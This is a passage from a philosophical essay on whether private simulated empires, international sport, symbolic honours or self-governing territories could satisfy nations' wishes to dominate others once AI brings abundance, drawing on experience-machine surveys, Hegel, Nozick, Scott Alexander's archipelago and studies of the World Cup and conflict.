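In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a device that could give people any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing it was all really happening. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just experience doing them. In a later version, he described a man whose wife, children and admirers are all secretly pretending to love him. The man enjoys their love because he thinks it is real, and he wants it to be real.

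A wish to rule can work in the same way. An Ardan who dreams of Beran submission would enjoy believing that the Berans had submitted, but the dream is for them to actually submit. Russell's man in the asylum had the same problem, because he wanted his enemy to be really harmed.

Patriots would be disappointed in a universe made for one person, because both their rivals and their compatriots would be imitations. A woman who wanted glory for Arda would be cheering with a crowd of characters while the real Ardans were in universes of their own. Ardans could avoid this separation by sharing a universe. Nozick considered a machine that gives the same illusion to everyone a person cares about, and found it less objectionable than being alone in one, but still objectionable.

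Later philosophers tested whether people share Nozick's reaction. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers gave the original story to 79 students, and 84 percent preferred reality. Felipe De Brigard had already tested a reversed version. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates to imagine learning that their life so far had been a simulation, and then asked whether they wanted to leave it. He told some of them nothing about their real life, others that they were really prisoners in a maximum security jail, and others that they were really millionaire artists in Monaco.

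De Brigard's students were much less keen on reality than Weijers's, though the reversal should have made little difference if people simply valued reality. This suggests that many people prefer whatever life they already have. To reduce this bias, Weijers invented a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine without knowing it and had nearly all his best experiences there. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked American adults about a machine that serves one person, and told some of them that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own.

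| Choice | People | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 79 | 84% |
| Leave a machine for an unknown real life | 24 | 54% |
| Leave it for a prison | 24 | 13% |
| Leave it for a fortune in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | 77 | 45% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 90% |
| Enter a machine for one | 140 | 58% |
| The same, after family and friends have entered theirs | 101 | 32% |

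The samples differ, and De Brigard's are tiny. Many people also ignored the instructions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's test rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. The encyclopedia also criticizes Rowland for not letting people answer that Boris's two lives would be equally good. That seems a bit harsh, since Rowland had people explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference.

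Together, the answers suggest that most people give reality some weight but would give it up for enough happiness. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still doubts that they value reality itself, and points to users of the online world Second Life who find meaning there.

These researchers mostly asked what would be best for the person making the choice, and none asked about ruling anyone. A wish for Arda to rule Bera is not mainly about one's own life. Arrieta Zefferino's experiment in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* comes a little closer. Participants made choices on behalf of someone whose beliefs differed from the truth. For 42 percent of them, only the truth mattered to that person's welfare, for 22 percent only the beliefs did, and for 29 percent both did. Nobody has tested whether people who want to dominate others divide in the same way, but if they do, about a fifth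 would be fully satisfied with a convincing illusion.

Letting people forget that their universe is simulated would not solve this problem. They would have to choose the universe before forgetting, and Yampolskiy wants the AI to follow what they would want after ideal reflection, when they would know exactly what they were being offered. An Ardan who wanted real Berans to submit would therefore know that the universe contained no real Berans.

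### What a partial substitute is worth

A private empire could help keep the peace even if it satisfied only part of the wish to rule. In the earlier example, two nations choose between sharing a thousandfold economy and trying to seize it, and ruling the other nation is worth 10. Suppose a nation that shares also gets a private empire worth some fraction of that 10. A nation that attacks gets no private empire if it fails and has no use for one if it wins, so a successful attack is worth 17.6 in every row of the table.

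| Part of the value of real rule that the private empire supplies | Satisfaction from sharing | Seizure pays if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 61% |
| A quarter | 9.4 | 47% |
| Half | 11.9 | 32% |
| Three quarters | 14.4 | 18% |
| All | 16.9 | 4% |

An imitation half as good as the real thing would nearly halve the risk that the nation was willing to run. The reduction would be smaller if the nation's citizens considered the offer an insult.

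In *The Virtual and the Real* (2017), David Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real objects made of data, and that a life spent among them can be worth as much as any other. He would therefore object to calling the private empire an imitation. Nozick noted but set aside the question of whether the experiences a machine provides make up a real world of their own.

Chalmers's view helps most when several real people share a simulation. If a thousand people live in a virtual city and obey its mayor, the mayor has real authority over them. The view may also help someone who wants to rule a people but doesn't care which, if the people in the simulation have minds. But someone who wants to rule Bera still has the wrong subjects, because virtual Berans, even if they are real, are not the people who live in Bera.

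### Submission from someone who counts

Hegel gave a reason to doubt that any ruler gets what he wants from his subjects. In *The Phenomenology of Mind*, two people meet, and each wants the other to acknowledge him as a free and independent being. They fight to the death to prove that they care about this more than about staying alive. But a dead man can't acknowledge anybody, so the winner spares the loser and makes him a bondsman.

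The winner has someone who acknowledges him as master, but he has destroyed the independence that would have made this acknowledgement worth having. Hegel wrote that the master has won only a "dependent consciousness". In *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel*, the philosopher Alexandre Kojève wrote that the master has risked his life for "a recognition without value for him". Only recognition from someone he considers worthy of judging him could satisfy him, and he considers the slave little better than a thing.

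Simulated subjects are an extreme case of this. Hegel's bondsman had a will of his own before he lost the fight, but a character that an AI designed to kneel could never have done anything else. Ardans who want the Berans to admit that Arda is the greater nation would get nothing from hearing it from a program.

But the argument counts just as much against ruling real people, so it does not show that a private empire would be a worse choice than a conquest. If Hegel is right, the conqueror of Bera would be disappointed too. Hegel was also analysing what recognition requires rather than describing how actual tyrants feel. Many tyrants may be content to be feared, since someone who only wants obedience does not need the respect of those who obey.

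An AI could also make the subjects more satisfying to rule by giving them pride and judgement and letting them resist for years before they surrendered. But each such improvement makes it more likely that the subjects are beings who can be wronged.

### Who the subjects would be

A ruler could have several kinds of subjects, which differ in what they would give the ruler and in what the ruler would do to them.

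| Subjects | What the ruler gets | Harm to the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Characters that feel nothing | A performance of submission | None |
| Minds that feel and resist | Real submission, by people made for the purpose | Severe |
| Minds made to enjoy serving | Obedience from people who never wanted to refuse | Disputed |
| Human volunteers who can leave | Obedience for as long as it suits them | Slight, if they really can leave |

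Characters that feel nothing are the only plainly harmless choice, and Yampolskiy seems to have them in mind. The ruler of such a world commands nobody, even if he has forgotten that his subjects aren't real.

It is also uncertain whether simulated subjects could be convincing without feeling anything. An actor can play a terrified peasant without feeling terror, and a single AI might play every peasant in the empire the same way. But a ruler who questions his subjects for decades will notice if their fears and memories are inconsistent. To keep them consistent, the AI might need to model the subjects' inner lives in such detail that the models themselves had feelings. Philosophers disagree on whether something could behave exactly like a person and feel nothing, so the AI's designers could not be sure whether the subjects they had made could feel.

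If the subjects can suffer, private empires could be far worse than a real one. If each of the 100 million would-be conquerors in the earlier example had a private world with 10 million such subjects, there would be a million billion victims instead of 10 million, all hidden from view. Yampolskiy hopes that "what happens in your personalized universe stays in your personalized universe", but that rule is acceptable only if nobody else lives there.

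If 100 million Ardans shared one simulation, they would need only one simulated Bera. But each of its 10 million inhabitants would be just as badly off as a real Beran under occupation.

#### Minds made to want it

An AI's designers could try to escape the dilemma by making minds that feel and are glad to obey. Steve Petersen defended a similar idea in *Designing People to Serve* (2012), arguing that it could be permissible to create people who by nature want to do work that the rest of us find unpleasant. On this view, a mind that loves serving is not oppressed, because its life goes well by its own standards and no existing person was altered to make it. Human beings did not choose their basic desires either, but got them from evolution and their parents.

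In *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), Adam Bales argued that if AIs matter morally, designing them to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. A parent also shapes a child's desires, but a good parent tries to leave the child able to choose a life the parent would not have picked. A servant's designer closes off such choices for someone else's benefit. The servant's contentment can't settle whether this is wrong, because the designer also created that contentment.

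The dispute matters more for dominance than for ordinary service. A mind that enjoys doing laundry could take pride in doing it well and do it for someone who treats it as an equal, but one made to enjoy being ruled would have to accept that it ranks below its ruler, which is harder to reconcile with self-respect. Willing subjects would also not satisfy the people who cause the most trouble, because anyone who wants to overcome another group's resistance needs subjects who would rather be free.

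The subjects' willingness to obey also might not last. Hegel thought the bondsman gains in the end, because by working on the world he discovers that he has "a mind of his own". If subjects can learn and reflect, some may stop wanting to obey. The AI would then have to either release them or alter their minds to keep the ruler happy.

#### Volunteers

Some people might agree to be ruled, and Yampolskiy's scheme lets users choose to be slaves. An AI could match them with people who want to command, but there would probably be too few volunteers. In the six-country experiment on paying for influence, more than twice as many people paid to keep control of a decision as paid to avoid making it. Even if everyone who paid to avoid it were willing to serve, which is very unlikely, there would be fewer than one volunteer for every two would-be rulers.

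Volunteers also need a way out, but two parts of Yampolskiy's proposal conflict here, because a man who has forgotten that his world is simulated can't ask to leave it. He would experience his servitude as something that had happened to him, and his earlier consent would not comfort him. Users of Nozick's original machine come out every two years to choose what to experience next, and a volunteer could use a similar break to decide whether to continue. But obedience that he could withdraw would not satisfy someone who wishes to dominate, just as admiration does not.

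### Separate utopias as a guaranteed minimum

Some people who discuss AI alignment online see private worlds as a fallback if bargaining fails, rather than as the final arrangement. In one version, the AI runs the negotiation twice. The first time, it treats each person as if everyone else's experiences were already what that person wants, so a fanatic who wants heretics to suffer bargains only over his own life. This round probably gives everyone a private world. The second time, people bargain with their real wishes, but if they fail to agree, they keep what they got in the first round.

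The option of a private virtual world would take away much of the fanatics' power to extort. In the earlier example, where fanatics were 1 percent of the population, everyone else could expect −9.01 if talks failed. If a private world is worth 0.9 to each of these other people, they would never have to accept less than 0.9. Likewise, a nation that wanted to rule its neighbours would get nothing for agreeing not to.

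The method has trouble when a man wants to see a particular enemy suffer, because the suffering is then part of his own experience and the AI can't simply leave it out. It could show him an actor or make a copy of the enemy who really suffers. The obvious rule is that nobody may simulate an existing person without that person's consent. One critic asked what would stop a majority from making an exception for someone they all hated. Like Cederborg's veto, the rule also wouldn't protect newly invented subjects, who would be safe only if enough of the people alive when the AI starts cared about them.

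Another objection is that separate utopias would waste resources. An empire with 10 million unfeeling subjects contains only one person who can enjoy it, and the same computers might have supported many happy minds. To a total utilitarian, a universe full of such empires would be a poor use of matter. Defenders largely concede this, but reply that private worlds would still be far better than an AI that killed everyone, and that people could reach better outcomes through trade. Most people also care little about what happens very far away, so a private world might give them nearly everything they want.

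Isolation may be a greater loss than waste. People spend much of their lives comparing themselves with others and competing against them. A world made for one person would end that, or replace it with contests against characters an AI had told to lose. Groups that could agree on a common world could share it, but rivals would find this much harder, since neither wants to live in a world where the other dominates.

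### Who runs the machines

The king of a simulated private universe has only the appearance of power, because whoever controls the computers can switch him off. They can also slow his world down, change its laws or turn his subjects against him, and he may never find out.

Yampolskiy acknowledges that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes or the physical world. He thinks the physical world should be easier to protect once most people and their complicated wishes have moved out of it. But fewer people would be left there to notice or resist abuse. He adds that a failure of the AI running one universe affects only that universe. But every universe depends on the AI that runs the hardware, so keeping them separate wouldn't protect them if that AI failed.

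Anyone who really wants to dominate others would therefore do best to stay outside the virtual worlds. If Ardans ran the computers and every Beran lived in a virtual world, Arda would rule Bera more completely than any empire has ruled a province, even if it never interfered and the Berans felt entirely free.

Suppose that moving into private worlds is worth 5 to each nation if both do it, and that both get 0 if neither does. If only one moves, the nation that stays out controls the machines and rules the other. As in the earlier example, ruling is worth 10 and being ruled is worth −20. A nation that wants to rule does better by staying out, since it gets 10 instead of 5 if the other moves in and 0 instead of −20 if the other stays out. Fear could keep a peaceful nation out as well. If it places no value on ruling, it should move in only if it is more than 80 percent sure that the other nation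 will too.

The two nations could let an AI guard the machines for both, as Yampolskiy intends. They would first have to agree on what the AI should do when someone wants more resources for a universe, when a subject seems to be suffering, or when someone outside refuses to come in. Whoever writes the AI's instructions would still have to combine everyone's wishes, which private worlds were supposed to make unnecessary.

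## Contests, symbolic rank and separate territories in the shared world

A private empire contains nobody that an Ardan wants to beat. Groups that care about real rivals could instead have a limited outlet in the shared world. They could compete under agreed rules, give one another titles and places of honour, or live in separate territories where each group follows its own customs, including obeying a king.

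### Whether football calms rivalry

The football World Cup gives one country a real victory, while the losers keep their land, wealth and independence and can try again four years later. But each tournament has only one winner, so if 48 equally good teams played every time, each could expect to win about once in 192 years. Most nations would therefore need other contests they could win.

The political scientist Andrew Bertoli tested the belief, held by many politicians and journalists, that international sport gives aggression a harmless outlet. He compared countries that barely qualified for the World Cup between 1958 and 2010 with countries that barely missed it. In the 142 cases he studied, the countries finished within two points of each other, so luck largely decided which of them went. Beforehand, the two groups had started similar numbers of military disputes, meaning occasions when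 a state openly threatens, displays or uses force against another.

The countries that qualified for the World Cup then started many more disputes than those that did not, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Their actions were also more violent. On a scale from 1 (threatening force) to 20 (starting a war), the median over the next two years was 15 for the qualifiers and 11 for the others. The effect was larger in non-democracies and in countries where football is the favourite sport. In *World Cup Soccer Linked to Increased International Conflict in New Study*, Leskin quotes Bertoli's estimate that going to the World Cup increases aggression about two-fifths as much as a revolution does. Bertoli found a similar pattern in 78 countries that barely reached or barely missed regional championships.

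Playing each other may do further harm. According to Dartmouth's *Nationalism from International Sports May Increase International Conflict* (2017), 9 pairs of World Cup opponents had a dispute before the tournament and 14 had one afterwards. These numbers are small, and a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the near misses. Dartmouth's *World Cup Contenders Beware* (2018) reports a later estimate that meeting at the World Cup made two countries' trade 12 percent more likely to fall.

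### What the same matches do at home

Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante (2019), in *Building Nations Through Shared Experiences*, studied the effects of football within African countries. They first used surveys that happened to be under way when national teams played. About 37,000 people in 25 countries answered within 15 days before or after one of 69 official matches. They compared people who answered before a win with people from the same country and language group who answered after it.

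After a win, the share of people who felt more attached to their ethnic group than to their nation was 4.2 percentage points lower, a fall of 29 percent, and trust in other ethnic groups was 30 percent higher. Wins in friendly matches had no clear effect. *Correction to "Building Nations through Shared Experiences"* (Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante, 2024) fixed a wrong date and a wrong score, and these figures include its changes. The original paper put the fall at 37 percent. In the corrected data, draws look more like wins, so avoiding defeat may matter nearly as much as winning.

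Their second test resembles Bertoli's. They compared countries that narrowly reached the Africa Cup of Nations with countries that narrowly missed it, in 109 cases between 1997 and 2015. Qualifying reduced the number of battles, riots and other violent political events by about 8 percent over the following six months.

The fall in violence is less well established than the change in attitudes. In a replication with the same title, Delpeyrou and the economist Simone Bertoli (2024) counted 41 errors in the choice of the 109 cases and found much weaker evidence after removing them. Campante and colleagues replied that most of the supposed errors were differences of judgement and that their main results still held. Their own correction replaced six cases with six others. In the corrected data, the main estimate is only about twice its standard error, and another statistical method gives a result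 that chance could explain.

The findings on football are compatible because Andrew Bertoli counted disputes with other countries, while Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues looked at attitudes and violence within them. The same feeling could cause both results, since doing well in important matches makes people identify more with their nation, and that nation has foreign opponents. In the corrected African data, a win over a traditional rival reduced ethnic attachment by about 7 points more than other wins did, although few people in the sample had experienced such a match.

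The evidence is less clear on how matches change people's treatment of foreigners living in their country. After wins by African teams, the share of people who disliked having foreign neighbours rose by about 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. IE University's *Politics on the Podium* mentions another African study in which winning brought compatriots closer but worsened their attitudes to refugees. *Sports nationalism and xenophobia* (Pinto, 2024) found evidence of a causal link in Germany between international matches, nationalism and xenophobia against immigrants.

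None of this tests whether sport can replace a wish to dominate. The countries Bertoli used for comparison also played football and had missed only one tournament. The countries that qualified could also act on their excitement by threatening a neighbour, which would be harder if something reliably prevented invasions.

Whether a contest helps depends on how much it satisfies people compared with how much it excites them. In the earlier example of a nation that wants to rule its rival, sharing a thousandfold economy was worth 6.9 and a successful conquest was worth 17.6. If a regular contest adds 1 to the value of sharing, it makes war less tempting unless it also adds more than about 2.5 to the value of conquest.

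### Choosing the opponents and the referee

Bertoli did not want to abolish international tournaments, and thought that the peace they might bring within countries could outweigh the harm they do between them. He suggested that hostile countries should not play each other, that countries with nationalist conflicts should not host, and that small regional blocs might enter joint teams. This may be good advice for avoiding wars, but it would keep apart the rivals who were supposed to get an outlet.

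Cha and Lim (2026), in *The 2026 World Cup*, count only four World Cup matches between countries in conflict with each other. Argentina and England played in 1986, four years after the Falklands War, and became fiercer rivals afterwards. In 1998 the Iranian team gave the Americans white roses, but the goodwill was brief. Cha and Lim conclude that sport can help bring peace only if leaders want it and quiet diplomacy has already begun.

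Both sides also have to trust the organizers. In 2026, with Iran and the United States at war, Iran's football federation complained that the United States, one of the World Cup hosts, had withdrawn visas from some federation officials. CARPO's *Peace by Other Means?* (2026) argues that the main host's conduct eroded the idea that football is neutral ground.

### Rank that lasts while others accept it

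Titles and places of honour are easy to create, but they matter only if other people treat them as honours. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Liberalism And Communities*, a reader describes a foam-weapon fighting club with knights, squires and awards for community service. Its camps can attract more than a thousand people. A knight has standing in the club, even though colleagues at work may never have heard of the title.

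Nations have fought over purely symbolic honours of this kind. In 1661 the servants of the French and Spanish ambassadors fought in a London street over whose coach would go first in a procession, and several people died. Louis XIV threatened war, and Spain gave way.

Diplomats later made the order of precedence less insulting. Since the Congress of Vienna in 1815, ambassadors of the same class have ranked by the date they took up their posts, so their order doesn't reflect whose country is greater. Another custom is for each country's copy of a treaty to name that country first. Every country can have this honour at once, but it won't satisfy people who want foreigners to agree that their country comes first.

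Nations can trade honours if one cares about them more than the other. Suppose Ardans gain 3 from walking ahead of the Berans at an annual ceremony, and Berans lose 1 by walking behind. Arda could give Bera trade concessions that cost Arda 2 and are worth 2 to Bera, leaving each 1 better off. If Berans would lose 4, no payment worth as much to Bera as it costs Arda could benefit both. Berans might also come to resent the ceremony more over time, or their children might refuse to take part.

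Some Ardans who want to rule Bera might be content if Berans bowed to the Ardan flag once a year. But Berans could stop bowing. If an AI forced them to continue, the ceremony would no longer be a substitute for dominance, because Berans really would be submitting.

### Territories with their own rulers

Separate territories let people live under a hierarchy instead of just acting one out. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* ends with a framework for utopia that has room for many different communities. The framework starts from a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like, but its rational inhabitants can leave and create worlds of their own. If you make yourself an absolute monarch and exploit everybody, they all leave. A world is stable only if nobody in it would rather live in another world that would also be stable.

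Real people can found communities, though they cannot create worlds. Under Nozick's framework, a community may be as strict as its members like, as long as it does not force anyone to join.

The essayist Scott Alexander described a similar arrangement in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In it, a wizard reveals uninhabited islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Each colony has a charter, which may establish a direct democracy or an absolute monarchy. A central government called UniGov forbids war between colonies and commands the only joint army. It also prevents pollution and other damage that spreads between colonies, and stops colonies from broadcasting to others that don't want to listen.

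These arrangements could satisfy many partial wishes, since each people could keep its own language, faith and laws. They could even satisfy some people who want to rule, provided others choose to obey them. Whether those others have really chosen depends on whether they can leave, what happens to children, and who enforces the rules.

#### Free exit

Suppose life elsewhere would be worth 100 to a king's subject, and the subject would lose 5 by moving. The king can lower the value of the subject's life to 95 before the subject leaves. If moving also means losing family, friends and a familiar language, the total loss might be 60, and the king could lower the value to 40. The king's power over a subject is therefore about as large as the subject's loss from leaving.

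UniGov gives free transport to anyone who asks for it and severely punishes a colony that threatens them or their family. But people who leave may still lose their families. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that groups such as the Amish and Hasidic Jews stay close-knit partly because members lose so much by leaving. Alexander expected poverty to favor communities held together by such barriers, and wealth to favor communities of like-minded people. If so, abundance would make it easier for people to find rulers they like and harder for rulers to keep people who don't like them.

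Nozick thought that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, which suggests that they could also sign away the right to leave a territory. That would make the territory more attractive to would-be masters but remove their subjects' main protection. Someone who signed at twenty might want to leave at forty and be unable to.

#### Children

Children born in a colony never agreed to its charter. Alexander imagines conservative Christians who start a colony and then have a daughter who is an atheist and a lesbian. She can leave, but only if she knows there is somewhere to go and doesn't believe that wanting to leave makes her wicked. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other colonies and how to reach them.

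Nozick saw the same difficulty. Children need to know what other lives are possible, but their parents may have founded the community to keep that knowledge from them. The parents can fairly complain that the compulsory class makes it harder to raise their children as they wish. But without some such rule, a hierarchy that began with volunteers would within a generation rule people who never chose it.

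#### A neutral enforcer

UniGov must be stronger than any colony, so whoever controls UniGov could rule all of them. Alexander's wizard removes this problem by being powerful and uninterested in ruling. Nozick acknowledged that people would have to find some way to choose a central authority and keep it to its proper job. An AI might serve as that authority, but its developers would have to be as trustworthy as the wizard.

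The enforcer also has to decide what counts as harm. If Berans feel worse off whenever Ardans get richer, an enforcer that treated their envy like pollution could let Bera block Arda's growth. To prevent that, it would have to ignore the envy, much as Harsanyi proposed.

Land is another limit, because Alexander's islands are empty, while most good land on Earth is already occupied. Founders can also use a territory as a base for wider ambitions. Astral Codex Ten describes a whites-only settlement of about 40 people in Arkansas whose leader has spoken of the work needed for "a second Hitler" to arise. He said he meant a charismatic leader who would advocate for his followers' interests, not a second Holocaust. Neighbours of such a settlement would have good reason to want a strong enforcer.

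### What each outlet can supply

The three outlets satisfy different wishes, and different people pay for them.

| | Contests | Symbolic rank | Separate territories |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partial wishes** | Pride and unity at home | Recognition | A way of life of one's own |
| **Expansive wishes** | Nothing lasting | Nothing lasting | Room to grow, up to the border |
| **Positional wishes** | First place until the next contest | A higher place while others accept it | Rank among one's own people |
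| **Dominance wishes** | Victory without obedience | Gestures of submission that others can stop making | Rule over people who choose to stay |
| **Spiteful wishes** | A rival's disappointment | A rival's embarrassment | Nothing |
| **Who bears the cost** | Losers, and foreigners if the contest inflames people | Those who take the lower place | Children, people who find it hard to leave, and whoever pays for the enforcer |

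Contests and symbolic rank better suit people who want to be ahead of a particular rival, while a separate territory works better for people who mainly want to live by their own rules. A territory could disappoint people who want to command others, because they might find as few volunteers to obey them there as in a private virtual world.

### Rule over people who refuse

None of this gives Arda authority over Berans who don't want it. Ardans can beat Bera at football, persuade Berans to let them walk first, or invite Berans to move to an Ardan kingdom. If Berans refuse the invitation, the enforcer protects them, even if 100 million Ardans want to rule the 10 million Berans.

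Nozick distinguished three kinds of utopian. Ardans of the first kind want their way of life to exist somewhere, and a territory gives them that. The second kind want everyone to adopt it but would use only persuasion. They can try, though under Alexander's rules a colony may refuse to listen. The third kind would force everyone to live the Ardan way, and they would oppose any framework that let people refuse. Nozick remarked that it is impossible to satisfy everyone when some people will be dissatisfied unless others are dissatisfied too.

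These people do lose the hope of an empire when they are refused one, and a football trophy may be poor consolation. But Berans would lose their self-government if the empire were allowed, while Ardans who are refused an empire still govern themselves.

If Arda is already strong enough to defeat the enforcer, it can ignore the refusal. The other nations therefore have to establish the enforcer before any nation's lead in AI becomes that large. Until then, even an ambitious nation has reason to fear being ruled by another.
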